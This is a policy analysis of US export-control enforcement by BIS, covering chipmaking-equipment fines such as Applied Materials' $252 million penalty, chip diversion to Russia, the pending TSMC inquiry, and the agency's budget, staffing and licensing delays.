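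Applied Materials partly built its ion implanters, machines that fire charged atoms into silicon to change how it conducts electricity, in Massachusetts. It then shipped them to its subsidiary in South Korea, which finished and tested them and sent them on to SMIC. BIS alleged 56 violations between November 2020 and July 2022, involving goods worth about $126 million. Mondaq counts 54 re-exports worth $118.45 million, while BIS's total also includes attempted shipments.

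The company argued that the Korean work amounted to "substantial transformation", a test that customs officials use to decide which country a product comes from, so the machines had become Korean and needed no licence. BIS replied that the phrase appears nowhere in the Export Administration Regulations, and that finishing the machines in Korea had not turned them into foreign products. It added that the regulations would probably have covered them even as foreign products, because of their American parts.

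An honest misreading normally brings a lighter penalty, but BIS also had internal messages suggesting that this one suited the company. According to Mondaq's description of the messages, employees wanted to get the Korean route working quickly and worried about licence delays, refusals and losing SMIC to competitors. In February 2026 BIS imposed the maximum fine of about $252 million, required two audits and issued a suspended three-year denial order. The staff and executives responsible for the shipments had left the company.

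Applied Materials said the Justice Department and the Securities and Exchange Commission had closed their own inquiries without action (Novruz, 2026, *US Department of Commerce fines 'Applied Materials' $252 million*). A written legal theory, even a bad one, makes criminal intent harder to prove, but it did not protect the company from BIS's fine.

At the company's usual gross margin of about 47%, the machines would have earned roughly $60 million in gross profit, so the fine was about four times the gain. This estimate leaves out the value of keeping SMIC as a customer, which seems to have been the employees' main worry.

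The suspended denial order could do far more damage than the fine, because Applied Materials makes most of its sales abroad. But activating it would deprive chipmakers in the United States, Taiwan and South Korea of machines they rely on. The President did not keep the ban on ZTE, a Chinese company, for more than three months, and he would have even more reason to lift one on a leading American toolmaker. Applied Materials has every reason to pay the fine and complete its audits, but the order would be a less believable response to another serious violation.

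### How heavy the fines were

Two other recent cases help put these fines in proportion. Exyte, a German engineering firm that builds chip factories, paid $1.5 million in January 2026 over 884 items that its Shanghai affiliate had arranged for Chinese suppliers to deliver to SMIC. The items were ordinary parts such as flowmeters, worth about $2.8 million, and none crossed a border during the transactions. Mondaq's *BIS Fines Exyte $1.5 Million For Unlicensed Transfers To China's SMIC* (2026) reports that Exyte knew where the parts were going but had not realised that a delivery within China could need an American licence. In the other case, Bosch sold Huawei about $72 million of sensors and automotive software.

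The table compares each fine with the value of the goods and with the company's revenue in its last full financial year before the penalty. It leaves out payments to other agencies.

| Company and date of penalty | BIS fine | Share of the goods' value | Share of annual revenue | Years since first violation | Years since last violation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seagate, April 2023 | $300 million | 27% | 2.6% | 2.7 | 1.6 |
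| Cadence, July 2025 | $95 million | 210% | 2.0% | 9.8 | 4.4 |
| Exyte, January 2026 | $1.5 million | 53% | Under 0.1% | 4.8 | 3.8 |
| Applied Materials, February 2026 | $252 million | 200% | 0.9% | 5.3 | 3.6 |
| Bosch, June 2026 | $36 million | 50% | Under 0.1% | 5.8 | 1.7 |

Exyte and Bosch both reported themselves, and both were fined about half the value of the goods. Bosch's fine was exactly half, the cap that BIS's guidelines set on the starting penalty for a disclosed violation that is not egregious. BIS then suspended about $3.6 million of the fine to credit Bosch for profits it was handing over to the Justice Department. Applied Materials was fined four times as much per dollar of goods. This difference gives a company that has discovered a violation a strong reason to disclose it, provided the company thinks BIS might otherwise find out.

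Seagate and Applied Materials both relied on a mistaken reading of the rules that suited them, but BIS fined Seagate 27% of the goods' value and Applied Materials 200%. The difference may be partly practical, because a maximum fine on Seagate would have been about 19% of its annual revenue and more than a year's profit, while the maximum fine on Applied Materials came to about 13 days' profit. BIS may also have judged Applied Materials more harshly because of the internal messages and because its machines make chips. Even so, BIS's current leadership has shown that it will impose the maximum on a large American company, which is better evidence of a tougher policy than any annual total.

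### The unresolved TSMC inquiry

A far bigger case, involving Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC), has yet to produce a public penalty. TSMC makes most of the world's advanced chips, using other companies' designs. In 2024 the Canadian research firm TechInsights took apart a Huawei AI processor and found a TSMC chip inside. TSMC had made the chip for Sophgo, a Chinese design company, and stopped supplying Sophgo after the discovery.

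Huawei obtained about three million AI chips from TSMC through shell companies, according to a TechInsights figure cited by a member of Congress who is quoted in 聯合新聞網's *美商務部次長：為中國空殼公司生產晶片違反規定*, a Taiwanese news report on a congressional hearing in July 2026. Reuters reported in April 2025 that TSMC could face a fine of $1 billion or more. That would be the largest fine BIS has imposed on any company other than ZTE, but only about 1% of TSMC's annual revenue.

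Jeffrey Kessler, who now runs BIS, called the reports "a huge concern" at his nomination hearing in February 2025. At the July 2026 hearing he said that making advanced chips for front companies breaks the rules and that the United States can investigate it, but he announced no outcome for TSMC. In its annual report for 2025, TSMC says that it notified the American and Taiwanese authorities in October 2024 and has been answering their requests for information since, but it mentions no penalty. BIS had announced no settlement with TSMC by late July 2026.

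In December 2025 the House Select Committee on China (2025) praised the Commerce Department for "holding TSMC accountable", but neither BIS nor TSMC has announced a fine. The inquiry is most likely still open or has ended without a public penalty.

TSMC argues that a contract manufacturer sees little of what happens to its chips after delivery and often cannot check a design's performance. This is a stronger defence than Applied Materials had, because the customer seems to have deceived TSMC. Under strict liability, it would reduce the penalty but not excuse the violation. A denial order is barely conceivable, since Nvidia and other American companies depend on TSMC's factories.

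New rules seem to have changed TSMC's behaviour more than the threat of a fine has. In January 2025 BIS told contract chipmakers to presume that any chip made with 16-nanometre or more advanced technology was a controlled AI chip unless it qualified for an exemption. That May, BIS created some doubt about this rule by saying it would not enforce a related regulation on exports of AI chips. In August 2026 John Moolenaar, who chairs the House committee, asked the government to remove the doubt, while acknowledging that chipmakers had generally complied (Tom's Hardware, *US lawmaker wants gov't to enforce regulation*). In November 2026 BIS issued another rule, which bars chipmakers from relying on a customer's own account of how powerful a chip is. TSMC then reportedly paused shipments to Chinese designers of chips for phones, televisions and cars (Morales 2026, *TSMC reportedly pauses shipments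 to Chinese designers*).

If the report is right, TSMC gave up lawful business to avoid a violation. A credible threat should have that effect, but here it also stopped sales that BIS may not have wanted to prevent.

### The claim of an 18-fold rise

BIS presents the growth in penalties as proof that it has restored deterrence. Kessler (2026), in *FY27 BIS Budget*, testimony to a House committee, said that total penalties had increased more than 18-fold, from $16 million in 2024 to $324 million in 2025. The rounded figures actually give a 20-fold rise. The Bureau of Industry and Security breaks them down as follows:

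| | 2024 | 2025 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Administrative penalties | $10 million | $108 million | 11-fold |
| Criminal fines, forfeitures and restitution | $6 million | $216 million | 36-fold |
| Total | $16 million | $324 million | 20-fold |
| Indictments | 112 | 162 | Up 45% |

Cadence accounts for $95 million of the $108 million in administrative penalties, or 88%. Without it, the total would have risen from $10 million to about $13 million. In fiscal 2025, which had almost the same administrative total, BIS completed 53 civil actions. Excluding Cadence, the average penalty per action was about $250,000. If BIS also counted Cadence's $45 million forfeiture in the criminal total, the company paid at least 43% of all penalties in 2025.

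The rise depends just as much on starting from 2024. Measured from 2023, it more or less disappears, because Seagate's $300 million fine that year was nearly three times the administrative total for 2025 and almost as large as 2025's civil and criminal penalties together.

In November 2026 the Commerce and Justice Departments broadened the claim further, saying penalties were up 18-fold compared with the Biden administration, according to BusinessToday's *US launches criminal probe into Megaspeed over suspected semiconductor export violations*. The figures compare 2025 with only the last full year of Joe Biden's term, so the claim is wrong if it refers to the whole term, which included the Seagate fine.

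Kessler also told the committee in July 2026 that administrative penalties for the year were already double those of 2025. The fines on Exyte, Applied Materials and Bosch, which total about $290 million, support this. One company again accounted for most of the total, with Applied Materials paying roughly 87%.

Annual penalty totals depend so much on single cases that they mostly reflect when a large investigation finished. Cadence's violations ended in early 2021 and Applied Materials' in mid-2022. In 2023, under Biden, Reuters reported on the criminal investigation of Applied Materials. The Trump administration can take credit for closing these cases and for the severity of the fines, but the investigations began earlier. The 45% rise in indictments is less dramatic but probably a better guide to how much more work agents and prosecutors completed.

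Penalty totals also leave out stalled cases. Former and current officials told CBS News (*Lutnick, deputies impeded probes into Nvidia chip smuggling, insiders say*) that dozens of cases had stalled in 2025 because of interference from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick and others. Lutnick's spokesman denies this.

### Whether companies still treat fines as a cost of doing business

The administration responds to doubts about the totals by saying that companies' behaviour has changed. In his testimony Kessler said that too many businesses had once seen export controls as "a cost of doing business" and that this had "changed dramatically". He cited the penalties as evidence, but no measure of compliance such as audits or voluntary self-disclosures.

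His claim is plausible for large manufacturers. A fine of twice the value of the goods exceeds the profit on any normal sale, so a company can no longer budget for it as it might have for a fine like Seagate's. The Applied Materials executives who approved the shipments also lost their positions, which may worry managers elsewhere more than a fine paid by shareholders. But the administration is asking Congress to raise the maximum fines because it says the present ones are too low to deter, which is hard to reconcile with a dramatic change in behaviour.

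Fear of a fine helps only if a company understands what the law forbids. Seagate, Exyte, Applied Materials and Bosch all misread the rules or failed to keep up with them, whatever their motives. Official guidance might have prevented some of these violations more cheaply than a penalty, but it seems to have become harder to get. At a meeting in March 2025, Kessler told BIS staff to limit their conversations with industry and announced more enforcement against China, according to Export Compliance Daily's *US to Shun Export Control Dialogues, Seek 'Massive' Increase in China Penalties* (2025). The Washington think tank CSIS found in *Trump Administration Ratchets Up Export Control Penalties* (2026) that government training and outreach had slowed while penalties rose, which makes companies' own compliance programmes more important.

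BIS still helps exporters, and its staff answered 35,516 telephone and email inquiries in fiscal 2025, about 15% more than the year before. The increase could mean that the service was good, or that companies had more questions because the rules kept changing and there was less training. A large manufacturer can pay lawyers to make up for the reduced training, but a small distributor may not realize that it needs to ask for help.

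Slow licensing can also weaken deterrence, because the longer a lawful sale has to wait, the more a company gains by finding a way around the licence. Applied Materials' employees gave fear of delay as one of their reasons for sending machines through South Korea. In July 2026 the senior Democrat on the Senate Banking Committee (2026) asked Lutnick and Kessler about reports that BIS had stopped issuing licences on time.

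## Western chips in Russian weapons after 2022

Seagate, Cadence and Applied Materials sold to customers they could have identified, but the makers of the chips in Russian missiles mostly sold to distributors, and the chips then reached Russia through other resellers. The war in Ukraine is the largest recent test of export enforcement for ordinary chips, which are cheap, sell in huge numbers and are also used in cars, phones and hearing aids.

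### The controls of February 2022

On 24 February 2022, the day of Russia's full-scale invasion, President Joe Biden announced controls to cut off more than half of Russia's high-tech imports. BIS issued two new versions of the foreign direct product rule, aimed at Russia and Belarus. *The U.S. Technology Fueling Russia's War in Ukraine* (Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations, 2024) reports that by September 2024 BIS had also added more than 1,000 parties with suspected links to the Russian military to the Entity List. The European Union, Britain, Japan, South Korea, Taiwan and several other governments imposed controls of their own.

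The US, the EU, Britain and Japan share a Common High Priority list of 50 types of goods that Russia's weapons makers need most. The list has six tiers (Risinger and Hilgenstock, 2026, *Russian CHP Imports Tracker*). The first covers integrated circuits for precision-guided weapons, and the last computer-controlled machine tools. Each type of good has a customs code, so researchers can track the trade in it.

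By February 2024 Ukrainian officials had documented 2,797 foreign components in Russian weapons, 72% of them American. Some could have come from old stocks, but Conflict Armament Research, which traces weapons, told the Senate subcommittee that a growing share of the American chips it examined dated from after the invasion.

### The routes

In *Using the financial system to enforce export controls on Russia*, Hilgenstock, Ribakova and colleagues traced how the routes for such goods changed. The table uses their figures as reported in bne IntelliNews' *Russian technology imports at pre-war levels, tougher export controls needed*.

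| Shipped to Russia from | Share in 2021 | Share in 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Western countries directly | 50.9% | 5.7% |
| Mainland China | 27.2% | 56.3% |
| Hong Kong | 14.4% | 19.3% |
| Turkey | 0.2% | 5.7% |
| United Arab Emirates | 0.4% | 4.2% |

Shipments from China include both Chinese products and Western brands. Hong Kong matters most for first-tier chips. Risinger, Talalaievskyi and Hilgenstock (2026) report in an earlier edition of *Russian CHP Imports Tracker* that it became Russia's largest source of these chips, although its sales hardly made up for what Dutch suppliers alone had sold before. They think some of the imports from Hong Kong are probably Western products resold at a markup.

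Exports to Central Asia and the Caucasus grew most sharply. The Senate subcommittee obtained export data from AMD, Analog Devices, Intel and Texas Instruments, four American chipmakers whose products often turn up in Russian weapons. Together they sent Kazakhstan over 550 times as many chips in 2023 as in 2021, and Armenia nearly 12 times as many. Yet *Latest developments in Russian imports of sanctioned technology products* (Simola, 2023) found that these regions still supplied only a moderate share of Russia's technology imports.

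A sudden jump in exports to a small market is easy to notice. The four companies exported far more to China and Hong Kong, and those exports fell over the same period, so chips sent on from there to Russia were hidden in a large volume of lawful trade.

In 2024 BIS tried to make shell companies harder to replace by putting 16 addresses in Hong Kong and Turkey on the Entity List. Axelrod (2024), then head of enforcement at BIS, said in a December speech that hundreds of shell companies at these addresses had diverted more than $130 million of priority goods to Russia. That is equivalent to about 1.5% of the $8.8 billion of such goods Russia imported in the first ten months of 2023.

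### Did the goods still arrive?

Russia's imports of priority goods fell by about 45% in the six months after the invasion, then returned to roughly their previous level within another six months. In the first ten months of 2023, they were only 10% lower than before the sanctions, according to *Challenges of Export Controls Enforcement* (2024) by the KSE Institute at the Kyiv School of Economics.

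The institute's 2026 studies are much more favourable to the controls, finding that imports fell by more than half for an extended period and have not returned to pre-war levels. But they use different data, because comprehensive Russian customs records are unavailable after 2023. Risinger and colleagues instead added up the exports that other countries reported sending to Russia. The Emirates publish no product-level figures, Kazakhstan's stopped in February 2024, and governments under American pressure have a reason to hide the trade. The researchers acknowledge that their method systematically undercounts evasion, so the true fall was probably smaller than they estimate.

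### How much more did they cost?

Import values don't measure how many chips Russia received, because prices also changed. The Bank of Finland study *From sanctions to price surges* used data from 14 countries and found that controlled goods cost Russia 75% more on average in 2024 than in 2021, while the price of other goods stayed the same, according to Ukrinform's *China raises prices on military-related exports to Russia due to sanctions*. General problems such as expensive freight should have raised both prices, so the difference is fairly good evidence that the controls made goods more expensive. However, some countries also raised their prices for uncontrolled goods.

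The Moscow Times (2025) gives an example from the study. Russia's imports of Chinese ball bearings rose 76% in dollars but fell 13% in number, so the average price doubled. If the 75% average price increase also applied to the priority goods, a 10% fall in their value would mean Russia was getting only about half as many as before. This is a rough estimate, because the two studies cover different goods and periods.

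Risinger and Hilgenstock measured the markup differently, by comparing the price per item that Russia paid each month for each type of good with the price other buyers paid, and capping extreme values. They found that in 2025 Russia paid China about four times what China's other customers paid, a premium of about 300%. But Russia's premium over the world price, across all its suppliers, was below 50% for most of the war and has recently declined.

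The two results are compatible. If China sells a part to most customers for $10, the world price is $30 and Russia pays $40, Russia pays a 300% premium over China's usual price but only 33% over the world price. Russia also pays little or no premium to its other suppliers for some of the most valuable goods. An average price can also rise because a buyer switches to better versions of a product. Risinger and Hilgenstock make no claim about what caused the premiums.

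A high markup could mean that resellers take the threat of punishment seriously and are charging for the risk, but the premium that Russia paid China did not jump in December 2023, when the United States threatened foreign banks that handled payments for Russia's military industry. Some of the premium may reflect the bargaining power of Chinese sellers. CEPII (2025), a French economics institute, attributes the higher prices mainly to larger profit margins for suppliers in countries that have not joined the sanctions. These margins cost Russia money, but they also give resellers a stronger reason to supply it.

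### A threat to Indian banks

The December 2023 threat seems to have worked much better in India. Indian exports to Russia in one tier of the priority list, which includes electronic components and navigation equipment, averaged between $1 million and $10 million a month in 2023. By June 2024 they had reached $69 million. In July the US deputy Treasury secretary reportedly warned India's banking association about such payments. Exports still rose to $137 million in August, perhaps because buyers had already placed the orders, but fell to $7 million in September.

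Risinger and colleagues mainly credit the American threat, though they think Russian and Indian efforts to balance their trade also contributed. Banks are easier to deter than shell companies because they have a lasting business to protect and usually need access to dollars. However, China still supplies about three-quarters of Russia's reported imports of priority goods.

### The Senate's criticism of BIS

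The Democratic majority staff of the Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations published findings on the four chipmakers in September 2024 and on BIS that December. The December report put part of the blame on Congress for underfunding BIS, although GAO, the congressional watchdog, notes that BIS had received more money in 2022 and 2023, partly for the Russia controls.

BIS's shortage of resources was clearest in its end-use checks. In fiscal 2022 and 2023 it made five checks for Russian diversion in Armenia and none in Georgia, even though the four chipmakers' combined exports to the two countries had nearly doubled in 2022. Neither country had a resident export control officer. BIS could send two agents to such countries to make 25 to 30 checks in a week, but it could afford to visit each one only every two or three years. Its main software also dated from 2006, and a search for a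 company could fail if someone typed "Inc." instead of "Incorporated".

The subcommittee also criticised how BIS used the powers it already had. BIS does not tell chipmakers what their compliance programmes must contain, and it reviews a programme only if the company asks. Between fiscal 2022 and May 2024 it reviewed only four programmes in the chip industry, none at the four companies under investigation. BIS warned that the Senate's requests for records might discourage those companies from cooperating with the bureau.

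BIS agreed that it had the power to require more. It argued that voluntary cooperation works better, because manufacturers and distributors run different kinds of businesses and because BIS can ask companies for quick changes without writing a new rule.

The four chipmakers' record gives some support to both sides. When BIS gave them customs data in early 2024, each found risky buyers in its distribution chain and took steps to end the sales. But similar data was already available in commercial screening software, and AMD found 11 more suspicious buyers when it ran its own special search.

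Conflict Armament Research sends manufacturers the markings on chips found in weapons and asks who bought them. By July 2024, Texas Instruments had answered none of the more than 100 "trace requests" it had received since August 2022. AMD took three to four months to reply, and most of Intel's replies took at least six months.

The third complaint was about penalties. BIS can treat a company as knowing about a violation if it was aware of a "high probability" that one would occur, but it had never brought a case on that basis. In January 2024 Axelrod said larger fines were coming, but BIS announced none in the next 11 months. The large fines that followed, on Cadence, Applied Materials and Bosch, all involved Chinese customers.

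### How BIS and the companies replied

In *The U.S. is failing to block China and Russia from accessing advanced computer chips* (Madhani and Boak, 2024), a Commerce Department spokesman said that BIS worked "around the clock" on a stagnant budget. Axelrod said in his December speech that BIS had about 150 agents and 40 analysts, compared with 32 million exports of dual-use items in 2021. He also said that BIS's work had helped break up more than a dozen Russian procurement networks, and that significant voluntary self-disclosures had risen by nearly 70% after BIS changed its policy on them.

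Lack of money explains the missing checks in Georgia better than it explains the missing rules for companies. The subcommittee proposed that chipmakers commission yearly outside reviews, as some financial businesses must for their anti-money-laundering controls. BIS would have needed some staff to supervise the reviews, but the companies would have paid most of the cost.

The companies denied supplying Russia. Texas Instruments said that any shipments of its chips there were "illicit and unauthorized". Army Technology quotes Intel as saying that it held its distributors to the same legal standards as itself. In Stout (2024), *Testimony of Michelle Stout*, Analog Devices said that it sells 75,000 products to about 125,000 customers and had found no case in which it or its own distributors diverted goods. It said it had also stopped its distributors from selling to resellers, brokers and freight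 forwarders, and had refused sales to about 5,000 actual or potential customers, none of them on the Entity List at the time.

Stout also described a gap in the law. Some simple chips that never enter the United States fall outside the Export Administration Regulations, so American companies may legally sell them even to firms on the Entity List. Analog Devices chose to stop nearly all such sales, but better enforcement of the existing rules would not make its competitors do the same.

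In December 2024, Senator Blumenthal, who chaired the subcommittee, asked the Commerce Department to investigate Texas Instruments (Blumenthal, 2024). He cited press allegations that the chipmaker had missed warning signs about three companies in its distribution chain, including surges in orders and Hong Kong addresses that front companies often used.

### What allied governments did

Allied governments had long coordinated their export rules, but Axelrod says they had no similar arrangements for enforcement. In 2023 the G7 countries and the European Commission set up a group to share information and methods. The United States also formed one enforcement group with Australia, Canada, New Zealand and Britain, and another with Japan and South Korea.

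The EU makes sanctions law, but its member states enforce it, and some had treated violations only as administrative offences. Directive 2024/1226, adopted in April 2024, requires member states to criminalise deliberate violations. For military and dual-use goods, serious negligence is enough. For the most serious offences by companies, national law must allow fines of at least 5% of worldwide turnover or €40 million. By comparison, BIS's fine on Seagate was 2.6% of the company's annual revenue. Member states had until May 2025 to change their laws, and the directive's effect depends on whether their prosecutors bring cases.

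Since March 2024, the EU has also required European companies that sell priority goods to buyers in most non-EU countries to include a ban on resale to Russia in the contract. Sales to close partners such as the United States and Japan are exempt. In June 2024, the EU began requiring companies to use their best efforts to keep foreign subsidiaries from undermining the sanctions.

A smuggler who lies about the destination will also sign a contract clause banning resale. The clause is more useful after a breach, because the exporter can then cancel further deliveries and the buyer can't easily claim ignorance. Like the American system, it relies on the exporter to notice that something is wrong.

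### How far the lessons apply to AI servers

AI servers should be much easier to track. The $8.8 billion of priority goods that Russia imported in ten months of 2023 arrived in more than 800,000 transactions, averaging less than $11,000 each. If an AI server costs $300,000, the same money would buy only about 29,000 servers. A handful of firms make the chips inside, so an agency could realistically ask them to account for large orders. That would be impractical for most of Analog Devices' products.

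Higher prices probably also harm an AI developer more than they harm a missile factory. A missile needs relatively few chips, which account for little of its cost, so the factory can pay several times the normal price. An AI developer may need thousands of expensive chips. With a fixed budget, a 75% price increase would cut the number it could buy by 43%. Partial enforcement can therefore achieve more against AI servers than it did against Russia's weapons industry.

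Shell companies and transit countries make it harder to keep chips out of Russian weapons, and the Southeast Asian smuggling routes show that they do the same for controls on AI chips. A sudden surge in orders from a new buyer is a warning sign in both trades. But smuggling AI servers can be more profitable, because one successful shipment is worth millions of dollars. A Chinese company can also use AI chips in a foreign data centre without importing them, whereas a missile's chips must be inside it.

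## The budget, staff and workload of the US export-control agency

BIS partly blamed a stagnant budget for its weak record against Russia's suppliers. For fiscal 2027, which began on 1 October 2026, the Trump administration has asked Congress to raise BIS's funding from $235 million to $450 million, with most of the increase going to enforcement. Critics doubt that money is the main problem, because they think BIS's leaders are holding up its work.

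### Growth since 2013

BIS's funding roughly doubled between fiscal 2013 and 2024, a 52% rise after inflation, according to GAO's *Export Controls* (2025). Its funded positions rose from 403 to 585. But 104 of the 182 new positions went to an office that protects American supply chains from foreign adversaries, for example by keeping Chinese software out of cars. Enforcement gained 76, for a total of 247, and Export Administration, which handles licensing, gained one, for a total of 218.

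At the end of fiscal 2024, 52 of the agency's 585 funded positions were vacant, which left a staff of 533. By April 2026 the headcount had fallen by 101, or 19%, according to federal personnel figures in TTNews' *AI Chip Export Drive Stalls Inside Commerce Department*, a republished Bloomberg investigation. That would leave about 430 people.

The workload figures in this table come from BIS, through GAO for 2013 and 2023 and through its own annual report for 2025.

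| Work completed | 2013 | 2023 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Licence applications | 24,782 | 37,943 | About 30,500 |
| End-use checks | 1,033 | 1,509 | 1,840 |
| Rulings on whether a transaction needed a licence | 2,222 | 3,411 | Not given |

Between 2013 and 2023, the number of licence applications per licensing position rose from about 114 to 174. End-use checks rose by 46%, about as fast as enforcement positions. This similar growth doesn't show that BIS had enough enforcement staff, because the number of checks tends to follow the size of the staff however much work they leave undone.

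GAO's main criticism was that BIS could not show how many people it needed. BIS last drew up a bureau-wide staffing plan in 2016 and stopped mentioning it in budget requests after fiscal 2017. In March 2024 it wrote a new assessment, which it said used a staffing model, but it did not give GAO the model. The Commerce Department agreed that BIS should write a long-term plan, but in December 2025 the department told GAO that it would not respond further to the recommendations.

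### What BIS has asked for

Kessler told Congress in July 2026 that the request would raise the enforcement unit's budget from $122 million to $301 million and its positions from 299 to 669. The number of enforcement officials overseas would rise from 25 to 65.

Most of the 370 new enforcement positions are for special agents. Roll Call's *Lutnick urges boost for trade enforcement at BIS* reports that BIS wants 290 agents and 23 support specialists for nearly $152 million. That is about $485,000 per position, which presumably includes equipment and the high cost of postings abroad. The other 57 positions are for staff who generate leads and help prosecute cases, according to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *BIS Looks to Significantly Expand Enforcement in FY 2027*. BIS also wants 38 engineers for licensing, and about $20 million for investigations unrelated to export enforcement, which the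 President uses to justify tariffs.

BIS may not have filled the overseas positions it already has. It employs fewer than 200 special agents, about a dozen of them overseas, according to RedState's *New Revelations About Lutnick's Security Detail Put Commerce's Priorities Under Scrutiny* (2026), which summarises reporting by The Atlantic. Some of the 25 overseas positions may be for officials who are not agents, but around half could also have been empty in November 2026.

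### Where the appropriation stands

Congress had not settled BIS's 2027 budget by early December 2026. For 2026, BIS requested $303 million (Axios, *BIS head defends budget hike request*, 2025). The House committee proposed the full amount (Export Compliance Daily, *House Funding Bill Backs Big Budget Boost for BIS*, 2025), but the Senate committee approved only $211 million (Export Compliance Daily, *Senate Funding Bill Has Smaller Budget Hike for BIS Than House Version*, 2025). The final budget was $235 million (Senate Appropriations Committee, *FY26 CJS Bill Summary and Highlights*), much closer to the Senate committee's figure.

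| Fiscal year | Request | House committee | Senate committee | Final |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2026 | $303 million | $303 million | $211 million | $235 million |
| 2027 | $450 million | $450 million | $414 million (draft) | Undecided |

The two committees' figures for 2027 are much closer. In April ARI (2026), an AI policy group, urged both committees to support the increase. The House Appropriations Committee's *H.R. 8845* (2026), reported on 15 May, contains the full $450 million. The Senate Appropriations Committee's draft (2026), released in November, contains $414.2 million, which would be 76% more than BIS received for 2026.

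A stopgap law funds the government at roughly 2026 levels until 11 December. As of 24 November, the House had passed three of the twelve annual spending bills and the Senate none, according to Akin's *The Midterms Reset The FY27 Appropriations Endgame* (2026). Democrats will control Congress from January and may want to revise the figures. The White House budget office has asked for another stopgap until 31 March 2027, with exceptions for urgent programmes. Akin's *Stuffed Agenda, Unfinished Approps* (2026) lists submarines, missile defence and NASA's Moon programme among these programmes but does not mention export controls.

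Stopgap funding generally blocks new programmes and can slow hiring, as Mondaq's *FY2027 Federal Funding* explains. A late budget would also leave BIS little time to use the money. At the 2026 rate, BIS would spend about $118 million by the end of March. If Congress then passed the Senate's figure, BIS would have to commit about another $203 million by 30 September, because only $94 million of the total would stay available after that. The House bill lets BIS keep $180 million for as long as it needs, so it would have to commit only about $152 million in those six months. Because BIS has to recruit hundreds of people, the extra time in the House bill may matter as much as the extra $36 million.

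### What the workload says about the chance of being caught

BIS carried out 1,840 end-use checks in 73 countries in fiscal 2025. Only 54 of them, about one for every 565 licence applications, took place before shipment, when a check can still stop the goods from leaving.

These figures alone don't give the chance of being caught. Suppose that a million shipments a year were worth checking and that smugglers diverted 1,000 of them. If BIS chose its 1,840 checks at random, each diverted shipment would have a 0.18% chance of a visit. If good targeting made diverted shipments 50 times as likely as the average shipment to be chosen, the chance would be about 9%, and 92 of the checks would be on diverted goods. But BIS could also check 92 diverted shipments if smugglers had diverted 10,000, each with less than a 1% chance of a visit. BIS can't distinguish these cases because it knows how many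 of its checks had unfavorable results, but not how many diversions it missed.

In its reply to the Commerce Department Office of Inspector General, BIS argued that its checks for diversion to Russia and Belarus worked because nearly 20% of them had unfavorable results. But officers found signs of a violation in only about 6% of the checks and could not reach a conclusion in another 14%. A high failure rate suggests that analysts chose suspicious buyers to check, but it might also mean that diversion was common. Checking a random sample of AI servers would give a better idea of how many are diverted.

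The auditors also asked BIS to estimate how many high-risk shipments it should check. BIS refused, saying an arbitrary number would push its officers to rush. The auditors pointed out that BIS already sets yearly targets for checks. Without that estimate, it's hard to say whether 65 overseas officials would be too few or too many.

If a dozen officers made 88% of the checks in 2025, each made about 135 on average, or more than one every two working days. Forty more officers working at that pace would nearly quadruple the total. However, the extra checks would go to less and less suspicious buyers unless BIS also improved its targeting, which analysts still do largely by hand.

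Counts of punishments are an even worse measure of detection. In fiscal 2025 BIS sent more than eight warning letters for every civil action it completed, so a company it catches is much more likely to receive a letter than a fine. Most convictions result from investigations that began years earlier.

### Slower licences

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) took an average of 38 days to process a licence application in fiscal 2023, 60 days in 2024 and 62 days in 2025, according to its own figures. In a July 2026 letter published by the Senate Banking Committee (2026), Senator Elizabeth Warren, the committee's senior Democrat, blamed BIS's current leaders for the increase since 2023. BIS compares 2025 with 2024 and says that little changed, despite a 43-day government shutdown.

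BIS has the stronger argument about the average, because 22 of the 24 extra days had appeared by 2024, before the current leaders arrived and before most of the departures. But the average covers only the applications that BIS has finished, so one that sits untouched for a year isn't counted until BIS decides it.

Other figures suggest that the backlog of applications grew. Two people familiar with the data told Bloomberg that BIS processed about 25% fewer applications in 2025 than the year before. A person familiar with BIS's operations, who defended the agency, said that companies had submitted 15% fewer. If both figures are right and BIS kept up with new applications in 2024, the backlog grew by about 4,000 applications in 2025.

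Some of the delay came from a choice to scrutinise companies on the Entity List more closely, which takes time. BIS says the Biden administration granted over 2,100 licences for such companies, whereas BIS granted only 16 between April and December 2025. But this scrutiny doesn't explain the delays for exports to allies. The Semiconductor Industry Association, which represents the chipmakers that want faster approvals, says applications to export chips to allies such as Canada, Japan and Britain took 76 days on average in the first half of 2025.

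BIS's Office of Enforcement Analysis both reviews licence applications and chooses end-use checks, so a licence backlog leaves its analysts less time to look for smugglers. Long waits also make evasion more tempting, as they did for employees at Applied Materials.

### Why prosecutors need licensing engineers

To win an export case, the government has to show that the item needed a licence. For a smuggled AI server, an engineer has to identify the chips inside, compare their performance with the limits in the control list, and apply the rules in force on the day of shipment. If the case goes to trial, the engineer may have to explain this to a jury and answer the defence's questions. If prosecutors could prove that a smuggler lied about the destination but not that the chips were controlled, they might have no export violation to charge.

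Nearly a fifth of the 218 employees in BIS's Export Administration had left by April 2026, according to Bloomberg's review of staff profiles and interviews. Those who left included at least 15 licensing officers, several engineers and the director responsible for chip licences. Former officials told CBS News that up to 50 skilled employees, including enforcement specialists, had left BIS in 18 months. A person who defended BIS to Bloomberg called many of those who left disgruntled workers who did not want to change how they did their jobs.

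BIS wants to hire 38 engineers, about as many people as Export Administration has lost, though not all of those lost were engineers. The new hires might still be too few. The number of rulings on whether a transaction needed a licence would rise from 3,411 in 2023 to more than 7,600 if it grew in line with the planned increase in enforcement positions. Sheppard Mullin's *More Guards, No Guides* (2026) notes that the request does not mention the licence backlog.

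### Would the agents pay for themselves?

Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick told Congress that enforcement agents "bring between 3 and 10 times their cost in fines annually", as Sheppard Mullin quotes him. At that rate, the new agents and their support staff, who would cost $152 million, would bring in between $456 million and $1.5 billion in fines a year.

BIS's recent results don't support a range that high. It reports $324 million in penalties for 2025, including criminal ones, which is 2.7 times the enforcement unit's 2026 budget. The 2024 total was $16 million, about an eighth of that budget. Most of the money in a good year comes from one or two companies, so the return on an average agent depends mostly on luck.

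To cover their cost, the new agents would need to bring in one more fine the size of Applied Materials' about every 20 months. That is possible, but the existing agents are presumably already working on the most valuable cases. If Kessler is right that they have more leads than they can handle, the new agents would start with leads the existing agents had put aside.

Even if the fines were paid, they wouldn't fund the agents' salaries, so Congress would still have to appropriate that money each year. The House and Senate bills let BIS keep payments for materials and services it provides, but their BIS provisions include nothing about fines.

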